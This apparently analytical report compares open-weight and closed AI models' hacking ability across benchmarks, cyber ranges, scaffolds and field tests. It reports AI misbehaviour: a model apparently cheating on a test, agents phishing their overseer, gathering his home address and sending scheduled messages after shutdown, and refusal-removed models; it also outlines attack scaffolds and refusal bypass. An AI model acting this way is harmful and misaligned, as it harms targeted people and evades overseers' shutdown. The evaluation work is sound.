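Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the US standards institute NIST considers it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimates that it trails leading US systems by around four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag. GLM-5.3's score on the Cyber ECI, an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, matches where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. The estimates probably differ because they use different benchmarks.

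In October, Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, its suite of multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents. The agent has to choose a route, connect dependent steps and recover from failed approaches. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that, in separate assessments, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12. The tests weren't identical, so the scores don't give an exact gap, but the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

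Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on this suite at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve scenarios early in 2026, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December. The first open-weight model to solve one was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, about seven months after GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of an attack but never a whole scenario.

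Kimi K3 did well on Irregular's shorter technical tasks. On the company's hardest suite, which involves open-ended vulnerability research on real targets, the model made progress but produced no verified solution. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying organised and efficient over a long operation.

Memorised code complicates some of these comparisons. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model found the flaw partly by recalling code from its training. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether memorisation makes the gap look smaller or larger.

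### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026, AISI published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed models in hacking. AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, and gave every model five attempts per task with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

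GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four difficulty levels, but only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI found that the same pairs of models also matched on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, so the result doesn't depend on the small budget.

AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated corporate network, using up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release. AISI's headline lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, at least on long attacks.

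AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a stalled agent lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of its plan.

The open models' lower prices partly make up for the lag. AISI calculated its costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so the real computing costs may differ.

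The saving is most useful on short tasks, where DeepSeek matched Opus 4.5 at about 1/45 of the price. On the range, one Opus 4.5 run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs, but the extra runs would add little if they all stalled at the same point.

### Kimi K3 and ExploitBench

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together later in July. They used the same range and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

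ExploitBench awards credit for 16 milestones. The lowest involve reaching the vulnerable code and crashing the program. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. A model can therefore earn a respectable score without producing a complete exploit.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
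| Tasks with arbitrary code execution (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the range (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the range (of 10 runs) | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The exact percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All of Kimi K3's score came from partial progress. Its one complete attack on the range gives only a rough idea of its reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 3% would finish at least one of ten runs about 26% of the time, and a model with a rate of 30% would finish at most one about 15% of the time.

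The size of the gap depends heavily on which closed models the testers choose. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the leading US models in this comparison were unnamed. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had given named results on ExploitBench and on a set of difficult CTF tasks:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF tasks |
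|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, 44 points below the unnamed leaders but only about six below Opus 4.8. The top score rose from 57.2% to 76.2% between the two publications. Changes to the test probably don't explain that rise, because GLM-5.2's score rose by only three points. The unnamed leaders were more likely newer models.

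Anthropic later ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had solved.

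These results suggest a large improvement over GLM-5.2, but they don't show that GLM-5.3 had reached the frontier. Mythos Preview dates from April, and by July the leading US models were achieving arbitrary code execution on about half of the ExploitBench tasks in the government test. The two sets of figures come from different testers, so the comparison is only approximate.

Partial success can still help an attacker who has some skill. Kumari also describes a test in which a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model runtime, and cost $20.40.

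### Tests in which open-weight models keep up

Axios reports that in tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed as well as leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test that the Israeli company A Security published in November 2026. The company ran two open-weight and five closed models inside its own system of four exploitation agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%. Each test environment contained 14 flaws, so DeepSeek led by about one flaw per environment.

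DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model at $9.54. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85. These prices cover the four exploitation agents but not discovery or coordination.

A Security created new applications for the test, so no model could have memorised the answers. But it gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, which removed much of the planning that an agent must do on a cyber range. The closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test doesn't show how the open models compare with Anthropic's.

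### Why a lag in months and a difference in score can disagree

To measure a lag in months, testers find an older closed model that performs about as well as the new open one and count the time between their releases. To measure a difference in score, they compare the open model with the best current closed models, so the difference includes the progress closed developers have made since the older model's release.

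CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February. In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, which scored 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview greatly widened the gap in scores but didn't change the four-month lag, which is the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the closed model it matched.

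A jump in closed models' capabilities lengthens the lag later, if open developers take longer than usual to reach the new level. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will match the leaps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Four months later, GLM-5.3 nearly tied Mythos Preview on complete exploits, an early sign that open models can match those leaps on at least one benchmark.

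The lag also grows between open-model releases. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June, but if no better open model had appeared by August, the lag would have grown to six months.

AISI's research on time horizons gives a rough way to convert a lag in months into a difference in ability. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can.

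If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same lag would mean that closed models could complete tasks 3.3 to 7.9 times as long as open-weight models could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did significantly better than AISI's trend predicted, but AISI couldn't say whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

Percentages can mislead too, because they depend on how hard the tasks are. CAISI allows for this by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

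p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If the weaker model has a 10% chance on a task, the stronger one has 53%. If the weaker has 50%, the stronger has 91%, and if the weaker has 90%, the stronger has 99%. The same lead can therefore produce a gap of 43 percentage points on hard tasks or nine on easy ones. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the other models' because the testers based it on ExploitBench alone.

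### What the ranges leave out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders, defensive software or penalty for triggering alerts. It contains an intentional attack path, and the agent starts with access to the network. According to TechInformed, the later of its 32 steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 reaches step 17 on average, so it probably completes less than half of the work in the attack.

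Testing without defenders makes every model look more dangerous, but it may exaggerate the danger of less reliable models most. Suppose Kimi K3 completes 10% of its attacks on the range and a leading closed model completes 65%. With ten fresh attempts, Kimi K3's chance of at least one success rises to 65%, while the closed model's rises to almost 100%. With 30 attempts, Kimi K3 reaches 96%, so the gap nearly disappears. On a defended network, the first failure might alert someone who then closes the way in, which would leave the original gap of 55 points.

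AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested only OpenAI models, so the results don't measure the gap with open ones. They do show that an all-or-nothing score can jump from zero to 100% between two models from the same company.

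A typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy, the simulated company, runs automated protection on its machines, but nobody responds to the alerts. It also has no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

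### Elicitation and safeguards

AISI says its tests probably understate open models' ability slightly, because it made no specific effort to get the best out of them. CAISI also used a general-purpose scaffold for GLM-5.2. A scaffold designed around an open model's weaknesses might reduce the gap, especially if Irregular is right that long-term organisation matters more than knowledge.

The comparisons may overstate how far open models trail closed ones for an ordinary attacker. The testers switched off the US models' filters, which would block many hacking requests from a normal account. A less capable open model without filters may therefore be more useful for some attacks.

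### Did distillation leave hacking skill behind?

Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking. The Decoder's explanation relies on an allegation by Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, that Moonshot AI improved Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain many examples of programming and general knowledge but few of exploitation. Kimi K3 could then have learned the general skills without the hacking ones.

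This is conjecture, and the evidence for it is mixed. Epoch AI found that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months in general ability. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in hacking. The larger lag in hacking fits the explanation, but the two figures cover different models and periods.

CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2. Its general ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, while its hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Researchers at Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios. If so, distillation did not leave it unusually weak at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro shows a similar pattern. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind in general ability, while AISI put it five months behind on narrow hacking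 tasks.

Open models may also be able to gain the missing skill through programming practice. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai calls the model's cyber capabilities "emergent" and credits its gains to further training on the same base model, including long programming jobs in realistic working environments. If accurate, Z.ai's account suggests that this practice can improve hacking without examples taken from a rival's model, but it doesn't rule out that the training used such examples.

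The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but even if true, that doesn't explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. A simpler explanation is that the closed models had just improved sharply, so any model a few months behind would have looked weak beside them. To test The Decoder's idea directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on another model's answers, remove the hacking material from only one copy's training data, and compare their exploit scores.

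## How much of the gap can scaffolding close?

Scaffolding can close much of the gap in finding software flaws, but there is little evidence that it does the same for complete attacks. In the most direct test so far, better instructions cut a closed model's lead over an open-weight model by about 70%. When the researchers added more information to those instructions, the open model did worse and most of the lead returned. Claims about the gap differ because people make three different comparisons.

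### Three comparisons

In an invented example, an open model solves 30% of a set of tasks without a scaffold and 45% with one. A closed model solves 60% without a scaffold and 70% with one.

| Comparison | Open | Closed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both without the scaffold | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Scaffolded open model, bare closed model | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Both in the same scaffold | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
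| Each in its own best scaffold | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

The last row assumes that the closed model does better still in a scaffold its developer built for it. The same open model has therefore closed half the gap, a sixth of it, or none, depending on the comparison.

Comparing a scaffolded model with a bare one gives the most impressive results. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which covers reasoning tasks unrelated to hacking, reports that a scaffold raised the small GPT-5.4-mini above two larger models without scaffolds, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on all four benchmarks.

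An attacker can choose the best scaffold for each model, so the last row is the most realistic. That row also tends to favour closed models, because their developers tune scaffolds to them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that developers' own scaffolds have an advantage of two to four points on programming tasks for recent Claude and Gemini models.

Refusals can reverse the result for an attacker without approved access. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of attempts at Cybench tasks and solved the other 9.4%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4%.

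For a scaffold to narrow the gap, the open model must gain more from it than the closed model does:

change in gap = closed model's gain − open model's gain

In the example this is 10 − 15, so the gap shrinks by five points. The gap can widen even when the open model has the larger percentage gain. If an open model went from 10% to 15% and a closed one from 60% to 75%, the open model would have improved by half and the closed one by a quarter, but the gap would have grown from 50 points to 60. On easy tasks, a closed model near 100% has little room to improve, so the gap will shrink whatever the scaffold does.

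### A direct test on finding flaws

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) gave open and closed models the same task of finding security flaws in the source code of a real product. The flaws weren't public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised reports of them. A scan selected suspicious files, a model investigated them and rechecked its own findings, and a separate review confirmed or rejected the remaining findings.

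The researchers then varied what the model received during the investigation. The minimal instructions simply asked it to look for vulnerabilities. The detailed ones listed types of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms. Six further versions added information about the code, such as a map of how its functions connect. The table shows confirmed flaws per run, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Minimal instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and code map | Best of all eight versions |
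|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 91.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

GLM-5.1 closed most of its gap with GPT-5.5 in all three comparisons. When both models had detailed instructions, GLM-5.1's count rose by 41 flaws and GPT-5.5's by 6.5, so the gap fell from 49.5 to 15. The gap was 8.5 if GPT-5.5 kept the minimal instructions, and 19.5 if each model used its best version.

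Detailed instructions raised Gemma's score by 62%, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5, but for Gemma that was only eight more flaws. The gap between the two models barely narrowed, from 67 flaws to 65.5.

Adding the code map to the detailed instructions reduced GLM-5.1's score to 42 and widened the gap to 38. A run cost $13.30 with minimal instructions, $70.80 with detailed ones and $24.10 with the map added, so GLM-5.1 may have found more flaws mainly when it kept working for longer. With detailed instructions, its false-report rate also rose from 13% to 28%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 10% to 6.5%.

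The scaffolds differed slightly, as GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the open models ran in a minimal coding agent called mini-SWE-agent. Galea Curmi and Wilde also warn that a model's score with minimal instructions could shift by a third between runs. That variation could explain Gemma's gain but is too small to explain GLM-5.1's.

The researchers also ran 24 combinations of model and scaffold with the detailed instructions. The newer open-weight GLM-5.3 found the most security flaws, averaging 121 per run, compared with 105.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 76.5 for Claude Opus 5. They didn't test GLM-5.3 with minimal instructions, so its score doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. They also left out the strongest closed models, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, and only asked the models to find flaws, not exploit them.

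### Incalmo

A scaffold can also take over much of the attack. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) describes a scaffold for attacks that cross several machines. Earlier systems had the model write each command, whereas Incalmo offers it five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search for information, and copy data out. Conventional programs carry out each action, using existing exploits for known flaws. Other parts of the scaffold record what the agent has learned about the network, suggest routes through it, and maintain access to machines the agent has taken over.

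The team tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts at each. Using Claude Sonnet 4, it reached at least one target in 37 of them. The same model reached a target in only three when it wrote its own commands under instructions from a security expert. Incalmo reached every target in nine networks.

The researchers then tried ten models on ten of the networks and removed parts of the scaffold:

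| Version of Incalmo | Networks in which the agent reached a target (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Model cannot consult the network records or suggested routes | 1 to 5 fewer |
| 19 low-level actions replace the five high-level ones | 0 with every model |

Model size mattered less than the scaffold. With Incalmo, the smaller models together reached targets in nine of the ten networks, while larger models writing their own commands did so in two. This again compares scaffolded models with bare ones, but the results within Incalmo support the same conclusion, since even the worst of the ten models succeeded in six networks.

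Much of Incalmo's hacking skill came from programs that people had written. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all five kinds of action itself, it failed on each of the three networks tested. Incalmo could still succeed when a model handled only one kind. The system therefore works where somebody has already written a suitable exploit. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

All ten models were closed. Singer and colleagues also tried open models but got no meaningful results from them. They say that DeepSeek and Llama 3 had failed to follow instructions or run commands correctly in the earlier systems. Without Incalmo, both open and closed models had achieved almost nothing. Only the closed models used it well, so it widened the gap between the two groups. Newer open models are much better at using tools, so the result may not hold for them. A successful attack cost at most $15,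 so repeating the test would be cheap.

### When stronger models gain more

The open models in the Incalmo study may have been too weak to use the scaffold at all. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar threshold in programming by running ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in the more elaborate OpenCode.

In fixing reported bugs, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. The weakest DeepSeek model gained little, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest gained only 0.6 points. But in writing a whole program, only the strongest models gained consistently. A long attack is probably more like writing a program than fixing a bug, so it is risky to assume a scaffold will help weaker attackers most.

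The pattern also appears in hacking competitions. *CTFusion* (2026) compares three closed models in two scaffolds on the NYU tasks. The better scaffold raised the strongest model's score by 5 points and the weakest model's by 1.7, which widened the gap between them.

Other studies found no consistent benefit. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with three fuller coding scaffolds, using four models. The fuller scaffolds did clearly worse in five of the 12 comparisons and clearly better in none. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents act when they should and hold back when they should not act. Changing the scaffold raised the open-weight Kimi K2.5's score for acting when it should by 17 points, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

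### CTF-Dojo and the difference between training and scaffolding

Training changes the model, while scaffolding changes the software around it. They are easy to confuse because they can raise an agent's score by similar amounts.

CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 hacking challenges for training agents. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two open-weight models attempt the challenges and kept 486 successful runs. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on these runs, then tested every model in the same scaffold on three CTF benchmarks. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, or weights.

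| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 14.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 20.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 39.0% | Not trained |

The largest model gained 11.6 points, which reduced its gap to Claude from 18.7 points to 7.1. More than half of the additional tasks it solved came from the high-school benchmark. On the professional tasks, the model rose from 5% to 17.5%, while Claude scored 30%. The scaffold stayed the same, so the whole gain came from training, though some of it may reflect familiarity with the scaffold, which was also used in the training runs.

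OpenAI saw little improvement from similar training on gpt-oss, which had already learned to work as an agent. The Qwen models started from a lower level and probably had more to learn.

The CTF-Dojo study also includes an experiment closer to scaffolding. The researchers gave models written solutions to some of the challenges, with the answers removed, and compared scores with and without these hints.

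| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 36.2% | 46.4% | 10.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 33.0% | 39.7% | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 30.4% | 33.9% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-Coder (open) | 23.9% | 32.5% | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 17.2% | 24.3% | 7.1 points |

The hints widened the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every open model, but slightly narrowed the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder. Whether hints narrow the gap can therefore depend on which models researchers compare.

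### OpenHack and other weak evidence

Rogier Fischer, chief executive of the Amsterdam security company Hadrian, makes a stronger claim for scaffolding. In Help Net Security's *OpenHack*, he says his company's free tool OpenHack proves that "security teams don't need Mythos to find critical vulnerabilities". The tool divides a program's source code into small areas, gives an agent one specific question about each, and has a separate agent check every suspected flaw.

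Hadrian's *OpenHack* (2026) reports that the company found hundreds of problems in a dozen applications used by the Dutch government. Cheaper models, which were not necessarily open-weight, also found the most serious one for a few cents per run. This shows that such models can find a critical flaw, but not how often they miss one or how many more a leading model would have found. Hadrian's press release (2026) says the company used an "advanced version" of the method in a custom scaffold, so the results don't directly measure the free tool's performance.

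APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) similarly concludes that much of the ability lies in the scaffold. Its author says he used his own scaffold to reproduce discoveries that others had credited to Mythos Preview, but this too is one practitioner's account of his own tool.

*The Agent Is Not the Scanner*, by a practitioner who writes as shad0wmazt3r, reports a controlled comparison of 11 models looking for flaws in 20 pieces of code, with and without "skills", which are written instructions on what to look for and how to report it. Models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The four models that scored below 0.60 without skills gained an average of 0.07 with them, while those that scored 0.75 or above lost an average of 0.04. Across all 11, the correlation between starting score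 and gain was −0.81.

Some of that correlation is probably regression to the mean. A model that does badly by chance in the first test will tend to do better in the second even if the skills add nothing, and one that does well by chance will tend to do worse. The result is also weak evidence about open models, because the only clearly open-weight model in the test, Kimi K2.5, lost 0.02. shad0wmazt3r also points out that the models had nothing to run or attack.

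### What a scaffold can repair

How much a scaffold helps probably depends on why the open model fails. Three of the most common problems have fairly direct remedies:

- **Lost information.** A scaffold can keep a searchable record of what the agent has found. Access to such records and to suggested routes accounted for between one and five of Incalmo's successes, depending on the model. But poor memory management does harm, and Hu and colleagues found that compressing the history lowered two models' programming scores by 3.9 and 4.9 points.
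- **Poor use of time.** A scaffold can limit how long a command runs, report the remaining budget and prompt a model like gpt-oss to continue when it gives up too early.
- **Malformed tool calls.** McGrath (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, dropped three small open models because they couldn't call tools reliably. He gave the rest deliberately brief tool descriptions and treats their scores as a lower bound. A scaffold can describe tools better, check each call and ask the model to correct mistakes.

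These problems may account for much of the gap on long attacks. Irregular suspects this is true of Kimi K3, but AISI could neither confirm it nor rule it out from its range tests.

It is less clear that a scaffold can give a model the skill to develop a new exploit. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran Mythos Preview and other frontier models in the same scaffold. The other models found many of the same flaws and explained well why they mattered, but stopped before combining them into a working attack. The difference most likely came from the models, since the scaffold was the same.

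The CTF-Dojo results on hints support the same conclusion. On challenges that involve exploiting compiled programs, hints raised the two Claude models' scores by about 6 points each and the open models' scores by 1 to 5 points. This suggests that a model needs some skill before it can use an explanation of how an exploit works, although CTF-Dojo doesn't report how many of these challenges had hints. Incalmo avoided the problem by using exploits people had already written, which isn't possible for a flaw nobody has exploited before.

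### Can search replace skill?

The best argument against this distinction is that an agent doesn't need much skill if it can try many ideas and recognise the one that works. Exploit development suits this approach, because an attacker can reset a private copy of the program and check each attempt automatically.

Checking progress after each stage makes an especially large difference. Suppose an exploit has five stages, and a weak model has a 20% chance of completing each one. If the weak model must complete all five in a single attempt, it needs an average of 3,125 attempts. A strong model with an 80% chance at each stage needs about three. If the scaffold can confirm each stage and save the result, the weak model needs an average of 25 tries at individual stages and the strong one about six. The strong model's advantage falls from roughly 1,000-fold to fourfold.

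This works only if the scaffold can recognise partial success and the weak model has some chance of completing every stage. More searching won't help with a stage the model can never complete.

A closed model can search too, so a moderate number of attempts may widen the gap before a larger number closes it. For a single stage that one model completes 1% of the time and the other 10%, independent attempts give these chances of at least one success:

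| Attempts | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 70 points |
| 200 | 87% | Almost 100% | 13 points |

Spending more on each task closed part of the gap in *Beyond Success Rate*. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench tasks when the researchers counted only its first $0.80 of spending on each, and 86.4% with the full $2.10. That narrowed the gap with GPT-5.5, which scored 94.1%, from 18 points to about 8. However, this calculation gives only the open model a larger budget, and CTF tasks are usually easier to solve than recent browser flaws are to exploit.

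Search also helps only if the model already has some chance of success. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 never built a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 did so in about 12% of attempts, and that gain came from improving the model rather than from putting a new scaffold around the old one.

### Newer models need less scaffolding

Developers increasingly train models to handle the planning and tool use that scaffolds used to provide. *Cochise* (2026) describes how researchers in automated penetration testing gradually moved to simpler scaffolds as models improved, but it argues that structure still helps smaller models.

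While closed models are ahead in this process, a scaffold can narrow the gap by giving an open model skills that closed models already have without help. GLM-5.1 gained a lot from detailed instructions and GPT-5.5 gained little, which fits this explanation. But closed developers may already have moved on to harder skills.

Open models also learn these skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed 34.3% of the reported bugs when run in OpenCode and 33.7% in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, so the elaborate scaffold added almost nothing. A capable open model in a basic scaffold may already perform close to its best on tasks like these. If so, an attacker would gain more from downloading the next model than from improving the scaffold.

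## What have such agents done outside benchmarks?

Agents running on open-weight models have broken into real organisations. The clearest reports, from October and November 2026, describe ordinary releases of DeepSeek and GLM rather than copies with their refusals removed. The agents tried many targets and relied mainly on known flaws and weak passwords. The most careful test on a live network used only closed models.

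### A field test on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents alongside ten paid professionals on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each participant received an account with a student's permissions, and the professionals had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers ran their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours.

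They scored each participant by adding up points for every valid flaw:

total score = sum of (technical complexity + severity)

Severity ranged from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Complexity reflected how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. A participant who exploited a flaw gained its exploitation points, while one who only confirmed it lost a fifth of that number.

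| Participant | Valid findings | Total score | Rank (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several closed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 15 |

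Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while gathering information. ARTEMIS used the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA but did not refuse, which is another sign that refusals depend on the scaffold and its instructions as well as the model.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. Another version, which used GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and came seventh. The study's summary mentions both the second place and the $18 cost, but they belong to different versions.

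GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high with the ARTEMIS scaffold as with CyAgent. On the Cybench competition tasks, it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. A scaffold may therefore help only on a large network. Much of that benefit may come from working longer, since Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours.

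ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people found easily. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw that required using a graphical interface, something ARTEMIS did badly. When the researchers gave it hints about four missed flaws, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. Bouchari and colleagues found the same pattern on practice websites, but exploitation appeared to be the harder step in Koyalwar's logs.

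The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The researchers also note that they had too few participants to draw firm statistical conclusions. They tested no open-weight models, so the study can't show how one would have done on the same network.

### A test on one person's accounts

In September 2026, Shrivu Shankar let about 100 agents spend five hours trying to break into his own online accounts. The agents ran on copies of GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash with their refusals removed. This is a rare public trial of uncensored models against real systems.

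The agents got into five accounts. Three were on old side projects Shankar had built, and the agents got into the other two by guessing passwords. They also reported three more software flaws, which turned out to be harmless or unconvincing. They found no zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in other companies' software, and they didn't get into his email, password manager or bank.

Some agents collected personal information instead, including his correct phone number and home address. Others made 16 attempts to trick him into helping them. A few of their messages arrived after he had shut the models down, because the agents had scheduled them.

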